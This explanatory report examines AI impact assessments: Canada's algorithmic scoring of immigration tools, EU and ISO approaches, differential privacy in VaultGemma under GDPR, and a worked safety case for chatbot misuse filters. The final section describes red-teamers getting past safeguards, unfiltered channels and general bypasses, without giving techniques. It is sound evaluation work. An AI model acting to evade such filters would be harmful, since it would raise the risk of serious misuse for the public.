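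IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) put the tools in Level II, with 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. If those maximums applied, the tools scored 41% on risk and 76% on mitigation, two mitigation points short of the discount. The tools would have stayed in Level II even with the discount, so the department had little reason to look for the extra points.

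IRCC declared several controls:

- training officers not to let the sorting influence their decisions
- a manual stating that the categories carry no guidance on an applicant's risk
- quality checks on whether officers reach the same positive eligibility findings as the tools
- regular reviews of the rules by experienced officers, lawyers, data scientists and executives

These controls earned no discount, but the role of officers probably lowered the score, less visibly, before the department reached the mitigation questions. The department answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added four points. It then rated the effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment as "little to no impact", at one point each. Its main reason was that the tools can only approve, while officers handle every refusal. It had therefore already counted the officers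 as a control when it estimated the risk.

That is defensible as long as officers keep the role. But the directive lets a Level II system decide without direct human involvement, so IRCC's low score depends on a safeguard that its level doesn't require. If IRCC let the tools refuse people, it would have to update the assessment, and that duty is the main protection against the score going out of date.

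The quality checks can also miss bias, although IRCC wrote that comparing the tools' approvals with officers' findings "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools". In an invented example, 1,000 equally routine applications arrive from each of two countries, and the tools approve the eligibility of 700 from the first and 400 from the second. Officers could agree with all 1,100 approvals, so the check would reveal no bias, even though 600 people from the second country would wait for a full assessment, compared with 300 from the first. To detect this difference, the department would have to examine the applications the tools did not approve. Officers may also share any mistaken assumption behind the rules, because staff wrote them.

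Outsiders can't do the comparison because IRCC withholds the rules and the sorting results to protect the integrity of the immigration system. But IRCC answered "No" when asked if the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", so the answer added no points for secrecy. That is correct if the question concerns only commercial secrets, but applicants can't see the rules either way. The form names its respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC".

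Small differences in score matter more near the boundary between levels. In a second case, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 30 risk points and Level I to a machine-learning model that helps manage employment insurance work. That is 24% of the earlier maximum of 126, and two or three points below Level II. The department therefore did not have to arrange a peer review, notify the public or carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for examining how a policy affects different groups.

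### Visitor visas and the peer review

IRCC has a separate system, also at Level II, for visitor visa applications from abroad. It learned its decision trees from past cases. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's impact assessment and peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

This assessment has a stronger control against the system influencing officers than the one for work permits. Officers handling visitor visas don't see the system's analysis or know its rules, so it is unlikely to sway them. Officers handling work permits receive a spreadsheet that shows how the tools sorted each application. IRCC relies on training them to disregard it, but they may still be influenced by what they have seen.

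The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out the peer review. Its reviewers examined how IRCC had built and tested the model, praised the decision trees for their transparency and endorsed retraining every three months. They also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain. The review is useful evidence about the model from outside the department, but it deals mainly with the modelling and not with how officers reach decisions. The claim that the system has little effect on people's rights depends largely on those officers.

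The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration, and about 5% were specifically about visitor visas. Applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them and compared waits of up to 400 days. One applicant wanted their parents to visit before a baby was due in November and feared that another refusal would hurt later applications. In the assessment, IRCC rated the impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

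These posts can't show how often the system causes harm, because people with problems are more likely to post and nobody knows whether the sorting lengthened any of these waits. But they do show that delay alone can harm people. A system that decides which applications move quickly affects people even if it never refuses anyone, so saying that it can only approve doesn't fully answer a question about its impact.

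### Compliance and quality

The public register held 18 assessments in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. A database that Joanna Redden of Western University and other researchers compiled listed 303 uses of AI by federal bodies, according to The Logic's *Canadian government used AI in over 300 initiatives*. Many uses of AI involve no administrative decision about anyone, so these counts don't show that departments had assessed only 6% of the systems they should have. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "and some are".

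The government has since published a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The study examined how the register describes systems and did not audit the systems or their impact assessments. To calculate an actual compliance rate, someone would have to identify which of the 409 systems support administrative decisions and check whether each has an impact assessment.

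Most evidence on the assessments' quality comes from close readings of single assessments. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one for a tool that assesses employee reviews, and criticised its yes-or-no questions and its lack of discussion of why the system might cause harm. The 2025 revision added more detailed questions and more room for explanation, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Even so, Das and Ahmed's team found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visitor visa assessment called for a long answer.

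The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has acknowledged some of these weaknesses. It wrote a guide to improve the "consistency and quality" of answers, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify departmental compliance", and proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. Departments must now approve their assessments. This makes careless answers riskier for a named official, but that official normally runs the programme seeking to use the system, so the approval is not an independent check.

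The same review included a proposed question about how the system affects people it wrongly includes or overlooks. For the work permit tools, this question would have directed attention to the routine applicants left in the slower queue.

*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the advocacy group AIGS Canada, asks the government to go further and require safety cases for advanced AI systems. A safety case would force a department to explain why a given control makes a particular harm unlikely, which a points total does not. The highest impact levels cover few enough systems, and serious enough harms, to justify this work, though it would be excessive for every small sorting tool.

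### Two designs without a fixed score

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. It recommends deciding who is responsible, when to carry out an assessment and who approves the result. The assessors then document the system, its data and model, where people will use it, and whom it may affect. They also record reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms, including those from failures and misuse, and the measures that address them.

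An organisation may define its own impact scales and thresholds for sensitive uses, but the standard has no common points system or discount for controls. Assessors can therefore write that an appeals process reduces the harm from a wrongful refusal but not from a data leak, but two organisations may judge the same system very differently. The standard is also guidance, without requirements or a presumption of conformity, so an organisation can write a cursory assessment and still say that it used the standard.

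The EU's version is a legal duty. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain users of credit-scoring and insurance systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. With the delay to the high-risk rules, the duty will apply from December 2027. The assessment must describe:

- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often
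- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The organisation must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template from the EU's AI Office, and update the assessment when circumstances change. It can build on an existing data protection assessment. The authority does not have to approve the results before the system goes into use.

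Article 27 of the AI Act differs from the Canadian approach mainly in how it treats human oversight. The Act requires every high-risk system to allow for effective human oversight, regardless of its other controls. A European department that improved its privacy protections would still need the same oversight as before.

Canada's rules are stricter in other respects. The AI Act generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Article 27 would probably not apply to IRCC's work permit tools. It would cover the visitor visa system, but the EU does not require a public summary of the assessment for migration systems. In Canada, applicants can read IRCC's answers, although these are incomplete.

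### Keeping the score without the discount

One advantage of a score is that every department answers the same questions and faces the same thresholds, so a manager can't simply declare that a system needs no human decision-maker. Low-risk systems get through quickly, which leaves experts more time for the others. Critics can also dispute specific answers, such as the five worth one point each in the work permit assessment. That is much harder when a narrative calls the overall risk "moderate".

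Comparisons between scores are limited because the same 52 points are 41% of the earlier maximum but 31% of the current one, and because different people may answer the same question differently. The Secretariat could measure how much answers vary by having two teams assess the same system separately and checking whether they reach the same level. If teams often disagree by more than a few points, one point is too small a difference to decide whether a system meets a threshold.

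None of these advantages depends on the discount. The tool could set the level from the raw score alone and report mitigation beside it, so a reader would see "55% risk, 80% mitigation" and a human would still have to make the decision. Departments would lose an incentive to add controls, but for most raw scores the discount doesn't change their duties. If the government wants to keep a reward, it could relax a duty only when the department shows that another control handles the same risk. For example, the disability benefits team could test how often the system's approvals are wrong, then ask to let it approve claims by itself while a human still decides every refusal.

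## Differential privacy: a mathematical guarantee within a privacy assessment

Canada's questionnaire gives departments credit for protecting privacy, but the usual methods, such as removing names from records, can fail. In 1997 the researcher Latanya Sweeney matched a medical database without names to public voter lists by sex, postal code and date of birth, and identified the governor of Massachusetts in it. The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) says these three facts single out 87% of Americans.

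Differential privacy, which computer scientists first defined in 2006, limits how much any one person's data can change what an organisation publishes, whatever an attacker already knows. Engineers can prove this limit mathematically. As long as its assumptions hold, the proof covers every attack on the published output, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas the tests behind effectiveness figures for brakes and filters cover only the situations tried. Someone assessing a claim of differential privacy therefore has to spend most of their effort on the proof's assumptions.

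### The definition

A mechanism, M, is a procedure that takes in a dataset and produces an output with some randomness in it. M is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one unit of data, such as all of one person's data. Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the output falls in S when the mechanism runs on D. S might be all the outputs that would lead an insurer to conclude that a particular woman has diabetes. The inequality then means that including her data can make such an output only a little more likely. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so her data can't make any outcome much less likely either.

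The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be. The last term, δ (delta), is a small allowance that lets this limit fail in rare cases. If ε and δ were both zero, no one's data would affect the output, so it would be useless. A larger ε allows more accurate results but weakens privacy.

### Randomised response

Suppose an employer wants to know how many of its 1,000 staff have used illegal drugs. Each person secretly spins a wheel that tells them to answer truthfully three times in four and to give the opposite answer otherwise. Someone who has used drugs says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is the same for "no". So e^ε = 3, δ = 0, and

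ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

The employer can still estimate the share of people who have used drugs. If 100 out of 1,000 people have, about 75 of them will say "yes", as will about 225 of the other 900. That makes about 300, or 30%. In general, the share of "yes" answers is about 1/4 plus half the true share, so the employer subtracts 25% from 30% and doubles the result to get 10%.

The estimate will typically be off by about 27 people in either direction, because everyone's answer contains noise. If the staff trusted someone to collect the true answers and add noise only to the total, the same ε would require an error of only one or two people. Near and Darais call the first approach the local model and the second the central model. Apple has used the local model to find out which emojis are popular, but it works only for the most popular ones. The central model is far more accurate, but it protects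 nobody if the trusted person leaks the answers.

### What an attacker can learn

Now suppose an attacker believes there is a 1% chance that a particular employee has used drugs. The odds are 1 to 99. Seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so with ε = ln 3 they rise to at most 3 to 99, a probability of

3 / (3 + 99) ≈ 3%.

With ε = 8 the multiplier is e^8, or about 2,981, and the probability can reach

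2,981 / (2,981 + 99) ≈ 97%.

Both systems are "differentially private", but in the second the attacker could go from near certainty that the employee hasn't used drugs to near certainty that she has. These figures are upper limits, and a real attack may reveal much less. But at ε = 8 the proof no longer rules out a serious loss of privacy, so any reassurance has to come from tests.

Repeating a release also weakens the protection. If the employer runs the survey five times with fresh spins, the five values of ε add up to about 5.5. Five "yes" answers from the same employee multiply the attacker's odds by 3^5 = 243, raising the 1% suspicion to 71%. Organisations that publish frequently therefore set a "privacy budget", a total ε that they won't exceed, and must stop answering questions once they reach it.

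### NIST's guidelines for evaluators

NIST wants to help buyers judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. Its final guidelines, Special Publication 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), do not set criteria for passing or failing. They keep the draft's list of "privacy hazards" and its pyramid, in which each layer of a guarantee depends on the layers beneath it.

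The top of the pyramid is ε. In the draft, Near and Darais report a consensus that a value of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that the higher ones don't always give meaningful privacy. They also warn that if δ is just over one in a million, a procedure can satisfy the definition even though it picks one person at random from a million and publishes that person's whole record. An evaluator has to read ε and δ together. The same mechanism can have ε = 1.45 with a δ of one in a hundred, or ε = 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰, so a vendor who quotes only the 1.45 makes the protection look stronger.

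The next layer is the unit of privacy, which is what the definition counts as one unit of data. Near and Darais think it often matters more than ε. If a taxi company protects single trips, an attacker can't tell whether a woman took a particular ride on Tuesday, but may still work out where she lives from the hundreds of rides that end there. Protecting all of each person's data together avoids this but requires more noise, so some organisations compromise. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a release that protected single actions, with enough noise to give 99% of users a stated level of protection. The most active 1% got less, and adding inactive users to the data would have pushed more people into that group.

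The algorithms and the software are below these layers. Proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them, so a small amount of noise added to a very large number can disappear. If a system lets outsiders write their own queries, an attacker can also write one that runs slowly, or divides by zero and triggers an error, only if Joe is in the data. The delay or error then reveals Joe's presence, however much noise the answer contains. Near and Darais therefore recommend well-tested software libraries.

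Noise also affects groups unequally. With ε = 0.1, a published count will typically be wrong by about 14 people. This hardly matters for a town of 10,000, but it could double the count for a minority of 12 or reduce it to zero, and a council might plan its services around the wrong number.

The bottom layers concern who handles the data and whether they should have it. Someone who steals the original records doesn't need to attack the published statistics. Differential privacy also doesn't protect any exact figures the organisation releases from the same records. Near and Darais add that strong protection shouldn't become an excuse to collect more data than necessary, and they call weak guarantees that only look protective "privacy theater". They hope the hazards they describe will lead to a standard and a certification scheme. That would help non-experts a good deal, provided the certificate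 stated the unit of privacy as prominently as ε.

### How Google trained VaultGemma

Language models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them, including people's personal details. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was then the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes its training.

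They split or packed the training documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program then repeated these steps 100,000 times:

1. It drew a random batch of about 518,000 sequences.
2. For each sequence, it calculated the change to the parameters that would make the model predict that sequence better.
3. It shrank any change larger than a fixed limit, so that no sequence could pull the model further than that.
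4. It combined the changes, added random noise and updated the model.

The noise was about 0.6 times the largest influence that one sequence could have. It makes little difference when the half a million sequences in a batch have similar effects, as they do for grammar, but it makes a detail that appears in only one of them much harder to detect. An attacker also can't tell which sequences were in which batch. The 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each one had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being selected at each step.

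The proof relies on this random selection. Google first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to random sampling to get the best guarantee for the least noise (Sinha and McKenna, 2025, *VaultGemma*). A developer who kept the simpler uniform batches but calculated ε as if the sampling were random could publish a figure that was too low, and nobody could tell from the model's answers. Outsiders can inspect part of Google's implementation because the clipping and noise components came from its own open-source library, which also includes auditing tools (Google Research, *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*).

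The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. At ε = 2, an attacker's 1% suspicion about the contents of one sequence can rise to about 7%. The δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, and Near and Darais want it to be much smaller than that. A δ of this size is less worrying here than in a procedure that publishes whole records, because with the kind of noise Google used, protection weakens gradually instead of failing all at once.

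Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% changed. There were no matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount. This supports the proof, since a serious error in the software would probably have produced some matches. The test alone would be weaker evidence. Even if the samples were representative, finding no matches in a million is compatible with a rate of three per million, or about 38,000 sequences in the whole dataset. The test also detects only exact or near copies, so it would miss a paraphrase that revealed someone's illness.

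### One person in many sequences

The guarantee protects a single sequence, but a person's details often appear in several. If a local newspaper reports a woman's illness and three other websites copy the story, the dataset may contain four sequences about her. Comparing a dataset that contains all four with one that contains none means applying the inequality four times, which raises ε from 2 to 8.

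| Sequences containing her details | ε for all of them together | Highest probability an attacker with a 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% |
| 4 | 8 | 97% |
| 7 | 14 | over 99.9% |

Seven sequences can come from fewer than seven websites, because Google selected some documents for the training mixture up to seven times, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. The table also leaves out δ, which grows even faster. By the thirteenth sequence δ exceeds 1, and since no probability can be greater than 1, this calculation then provides no guarantee. A more precise analysis of the noise might give a stronger result, but Google's published guarantee is per sequence and includes no figure for a person.

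The protection that differential privacy gives a person depends on the unit of privacy, much as the share of harm a filter lets through depends on how much of the traffic it covers. ε = 2 accurately describes the protection of a sequence, but it is a poor measure of the protection of a person whose details have spread across the web. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact found in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain. They also say that protecting users rather than sequences would be better where data clearly belong to particular users.

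Web text is rarely easy to divide by person. If somebody publishes an email that one person wrote about another, it isn't obvious whose data the email is, and Near and Darais accept that it may be impossible to define a meaningful unit for such material. To guarantee privacy for each person, Google would have had to find everyone mentioned in 13 trillion tokens. Its choice of unit was reasonable, but it should have claimed only what the proof covers. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page states that the model "Helps ensure privacy compliance", which a compliance officer could easily take as a claim about people.

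Data also leaked through other routes. VaultGemma's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, came from earlier models and had no differential privacy. This leak is probably small, since a tokenizer is mostly a list of common word fragments. A larger concern is that Google trained VaultGemma on the same dataset as Gemma 2 27B, an openly available model without differential privacy. An attacker looking for the woman's illness can query the older model instead. VaultGemma adds little to what that attacker can learn, but it doesn't protect against leaks from models Google has already released.

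### The cost in accuracy

The noise added for differential privacy reduces a model's performance. Google's own results for VaultGemma contradict SiliconANGLE's (2025) report that the model made differential privacy possible "without any performance hit". Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

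| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy: school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA: everyday social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google summarises this as the performance of a non-private model from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. The largest relative loss is in general knowledge. Some loss there is hard to avoid because the training program treats a rare fact about a river the same way as a rare fact about a patient, so the noise hides both.

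A year later, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examined open-ended text that the models generated. It scored them with FactScore, the share of statements in a text that a reference source supports. VaultGemma averaged 39.5% on science topics, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B, and also scored lower on the other two sets of topics (43.2% against 51.9%, and 22.0% against 26.6%). A company that chose VaultGemma to protect people in the training data might therefore give its customers more false statements, some of them about real people. The company has to assess this separately from the privacy risk because it is a different harm and affects different people.

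### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information, so it covers a model itself only if the model contains personal data. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, how to apply this to AI. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous because it stores only numbers.

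The EDPB sets two conditions, both of which must hold for every person in the training data. The likelihood of extracting training data about people directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so the test is harder to meet for a model that the public can download than for one that only employees can access.

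The EDPB's opinion names differential privacy among the methods that count in a developer's favour, but no single method is conclusive, and the opinion gives no acceptable value of ε. Authorities should also look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, limited the model's outputs, and tested the model. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. A differential privacy proof is not limited to particular attacks, and an authority should give it considerable weight when its unit of protection is a person and its ε is small.

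VaultGemma's proof doesn't meet the first of those requirements, and it meets the second only if 2 counts as small. A fact about a named person is still personal data when it appears in many sequences, even if the person is famous, and Google expects the model to provide such facts. VaultGemma would therefore probably fail the EDPB's test for at least some people, although the risk for someone mentioned once is very low. A national authority would have to decide the case, and a court could disagree with it.

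### A hospital's data protection impact assessment

The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe what the organisation will do and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures that will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult its data protection authority. When a developer claims that a model is anonymous, the EDPB wants authorities to check these assessments, the threat model and the test reports.

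Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts letters to patients, and plans to train VaultGemma further on 200,000 of its old letters. Its first mistake could be to record the model as "differentially private". Google's guarantee covers only Google's training data, so the letters have no such protection if the hospital trains on them without differential privacy. Conversely, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that adding differential privacy only in the later training leaves the original data exposed and creates a "false sense of security".

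The hospital therefore needs differential privacy in its own training, and unlike Google it knows which patient each letter concerns. It could use at most ten letters per patient and aim for a total ε of 2 for each patient. By simple addition, that leaves an ε of 0.2 per letter, which requires much more noise. With only 200,000 letters, the drafts may be too poor to use. The hospital would then have to choose between a weaker guarantee, a simpler tool and no model.

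If the drafts are good enough, the proof settles one entry in the assessment, the risk that someone with access to the model learns what a particular patient's letters contained. Assessors still need to treat that entry with care, because a letter about one patient may mention her sister, whose details may also appear in other patients' letters.

The guarantee doesn't determine whether the hospital may use the letters. Patients supplied the information for their treatment, and the GDPR gives health data special protection, so the hospital needs a legal basis for training a model on the letters. The EDPB notes that authorities can fine an organisation that used data unlawfully, or order it to erase the dataset or even the model. But if the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect its later use. This gives a developer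 with unlawfully collected data a strong motive to claim anonymity. The EDPB says that asserting anonymity isn't enough and that authorities can still act against the original collection, but this works only if they closely examine claims like "ε = 2".

Differential privacy also doesn't prevent harmful conclusions about groups. The model might learn that letters to people from one housing estate often mention alcohol, and a doctor who reads its drafts might start to treat everyone from the estate with suspicion. A woman who lives there would face this suspicion even if the hospital had left her letters out of the training data, so it isn't a loss of her privacy under differential privacy's definition. Adding more noise isn't a neat solution, because the hospital wants the model to learn patterns across many patients. The hospital has to decide which patterns are acceptable and check the drafts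 for unacceptable ones.

Finally, staff will type new patients' details into the model every day. The EDPB states that the GDPR applies to data collected this way even when the model is anonymous. The noise added during training does not protect these details, so the hospital needs separate rules on who can see the prompts, how long it keeps them, and who checks a draft before it goes to a patient.

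## A worked safety case for filters against AI misuse

The filters that stop a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon have no proof behind them like the one for differential privacy. Developers test these filters by paying skilled people to get past them, and report the hours of effort or the number of successful attempts. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind acknowledge that such red-teaming measures how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

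A month later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) set out one way to relate the two. Its safety case is for an imaginary developer whose assistant, without safeguards, would give real help to people planning large-scale harm. The test results are also imaginary, so the paper shows how such an argument could fit together, but not that any product is safe.

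### The claims

The top claim is that the assistant raises the expected harm from one class of misuse by no more than a chosen limit. Three claims support it:

1. The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known pathway.
2. While the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the added risk on that pathway stays below the limit.
3. The safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the product is available.

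A lot depends on the first claim. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the rest of the safety case doesn't cover trained specialists, well-funded groups or a pathway that nobody thought of. The developer rules these out by testing the model for dangerous abilities and having experts interpret the results.

To support the second claim, the developer must show that its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead, that this estimate is below the limit, and that it will correct any problem within a month. Its safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily updates to fix those weaknesses.

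The developer also picks the limit by turning the risk levels in its own safety policy into numbers. Two companies could choose different limits and both pass, as with the draft European risk standard.

### Measuring effort

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps a novice would need help with. Each tester then tries to get useful answers from the protected assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This produces a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.

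The developer measures account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost them. The developer then adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that testers can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend.

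Real testers can measure effort in this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts took 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as the other's. The Institute, where several of Clymer's co-authors work, also found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a claim that nobody could get past the safeguards would have been false for all of them. A developer has to argue instead that the effort would deter most people who might cause harm.

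### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues make that argument with an "uplift model", which estimates the extra harm that the assistant makes possible. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year (those lasting more than two weeks), and D is the average harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral averages that chance over all attempts.

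The developer calculates R without the assistant, with the unprotected assistant and with the protected one. Only p(t) changes between these calculations. Safeguards lower p(t) by slowing users down. A novice who would have reached a certain point after three months without safeguards is delayed by the time it takes to get the necessary requests past them.

In an invented example, people make 100 attempts a year, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. Of these, 80 attempts end after one month and 20 last six months. The red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards would take half of a novice's time, so a novice would achieve as much in six months with the protected assistant as in three with the unprotected one.

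| | No assistant | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in one month (80 attempts) | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of success in six months (20 attempts) | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| Average chance of success | 1% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Expected yearly harm (units) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |

The assistant adds 2,000 units of harm a year without safeguards and 200 with them, so the safeguards remove 90% of the added harm even though persistent people still get through them. If the limit is an increase of 250 units a year, the assistant with safeguards is within it.

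Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. If just five more people a year tried because the assistant exists, the protected total would be 105 × 1,000 × 1.2% = 1,260 units, and the increase of 260 would exceed the limit. Red-teaming can't detect this effect, because the effect depends on what people decide before they encounter the safeguards.

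### An unfiltered channel

Now suppose that 5% of attempts go through a channel without any safeguards, such as an old version of the product that a business partner still runs. Expected harm becomes

0.95 × 1,200 + 0.05 × 3,000 = 1,290 units.

The increase is 290, so the safety case fails, even though the safeguards have not changed. The coverage formula gives the same answer. Safeguards that remove 90% of the added harm on 95% of attempts let through 14.5% of the total, and 14.5% of 2,000 is 290. To stay within the limit, no more than about 2.8% of attempts can go unfiltered.

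Even 5% is optimistic if attackers look for the open channel. If 30% of attempts go through it, the increase is 740 units, and if all of them do, it is the full 2,000. In the 30% case, perfect filters on the main product would still leave an increase of 600, so the developer would have to close the channel or protect it.

A red team with access to every channel would probably find this gap, since its members are paid more if they get past the filters. A team with access only to the main product would produce the same effort curves whether or not the gap existed. Uber's test cars had a similar problem, because tests of Volvo's emergency braking did not show how the cars would perform in the mode where Uber had switched it off.

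### One month to respond

Safeguards can also fail after release, when many more people look for weaknesses and share what they find. The imaginary developer's policy is therefore to release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keep the red team working while the assistant is available, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk crosses the limit.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which someone discovers a general way past all the safeguards. Harm takes time to rise because a novice still needs weeks or months to finish an attempt. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responds within one month is in time. They chose one month arbitrarily and accept that it would be too slow for harms that take only a few days or a handful of requests. How to deal with those harms is an open question.

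The invented case has a smaller margin. If the added harm rose steadily from 200 to 2,000 units over the six months after a failure, it would pass 250 in about five days and reach 500 within a month. The assistant therefore passes on today's estimate but fails the one-month forecast that the second claim requires. If the added harm started at 20 units instead of 200, it would pass 250 in about three weeks, which is still less than a month.

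The simulation also assumes that news of the weakness doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic. The only evidence that the developer will act in time is its own written policy, yet it has a reason to delay because it would lose customers by restricting a popular product. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response in drills before release. Records of successful drills, or of quick responses to earlier failures, would be better evidence than the policy alone.

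### What the claims rest on

| Claim | Support for it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices on one pathway matter | Tests of the model's abilities, which experts interpret | Measurement and judgement |
| The test requests resemble real ones | Experts' opinion | Judgement |
| Testers are at least as able as real novices | Hiring, pay and access arrangements | Records and judgement |
| The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the real ones | Comparison of the two, and experts' view of how novices work | Records and judgement |
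| The model behaves alike in tests and in use | Reasoning about its likely goals and abilities | Judgement |
| The developer doesn't overstate the time that bans cost | A separate test, with experts' adjustments | Measurement and judgement |
| The uplift model doesn't understate the risk | Experts' opinion | Judgement |
| The developer will respond in time and keep the safeguards | Written policies | Promise |

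The effort curves are the most direct measurement in the exercise, but they are only one input to the risk estimate. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm from each success and people's patience. Using expert judgement is reasonable where no data exist, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. But readers could mistake a final figure such as 200 for a measurement, when most of its inputs are expert estimates.

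The premise that the requests are representative is the hardest to test. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when many routes lead to the same kind of harm. They suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, reasoning that anyone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. This makes the test more cautious for the routes the experts listed, but not for any they missed. A second group of experts could write its own requests without seeing the first set, and a large difference between the two results would be a warning that the requests may not be representative.

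The premise about testers has better support. The developer hires contractors for their skill, pays bonuses for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The contractors can pick the easiest requests and make them in any order, whereas a real novice needs particular answers at particular times. But *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier paper that Clymer co-wrote, warns that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", and that comparing testers with real attackers means first working out who the attackers are and how motivated they would be. A small team may also miss something that one in a million users finds and shares, which the continuing tests after release are meant to catch.

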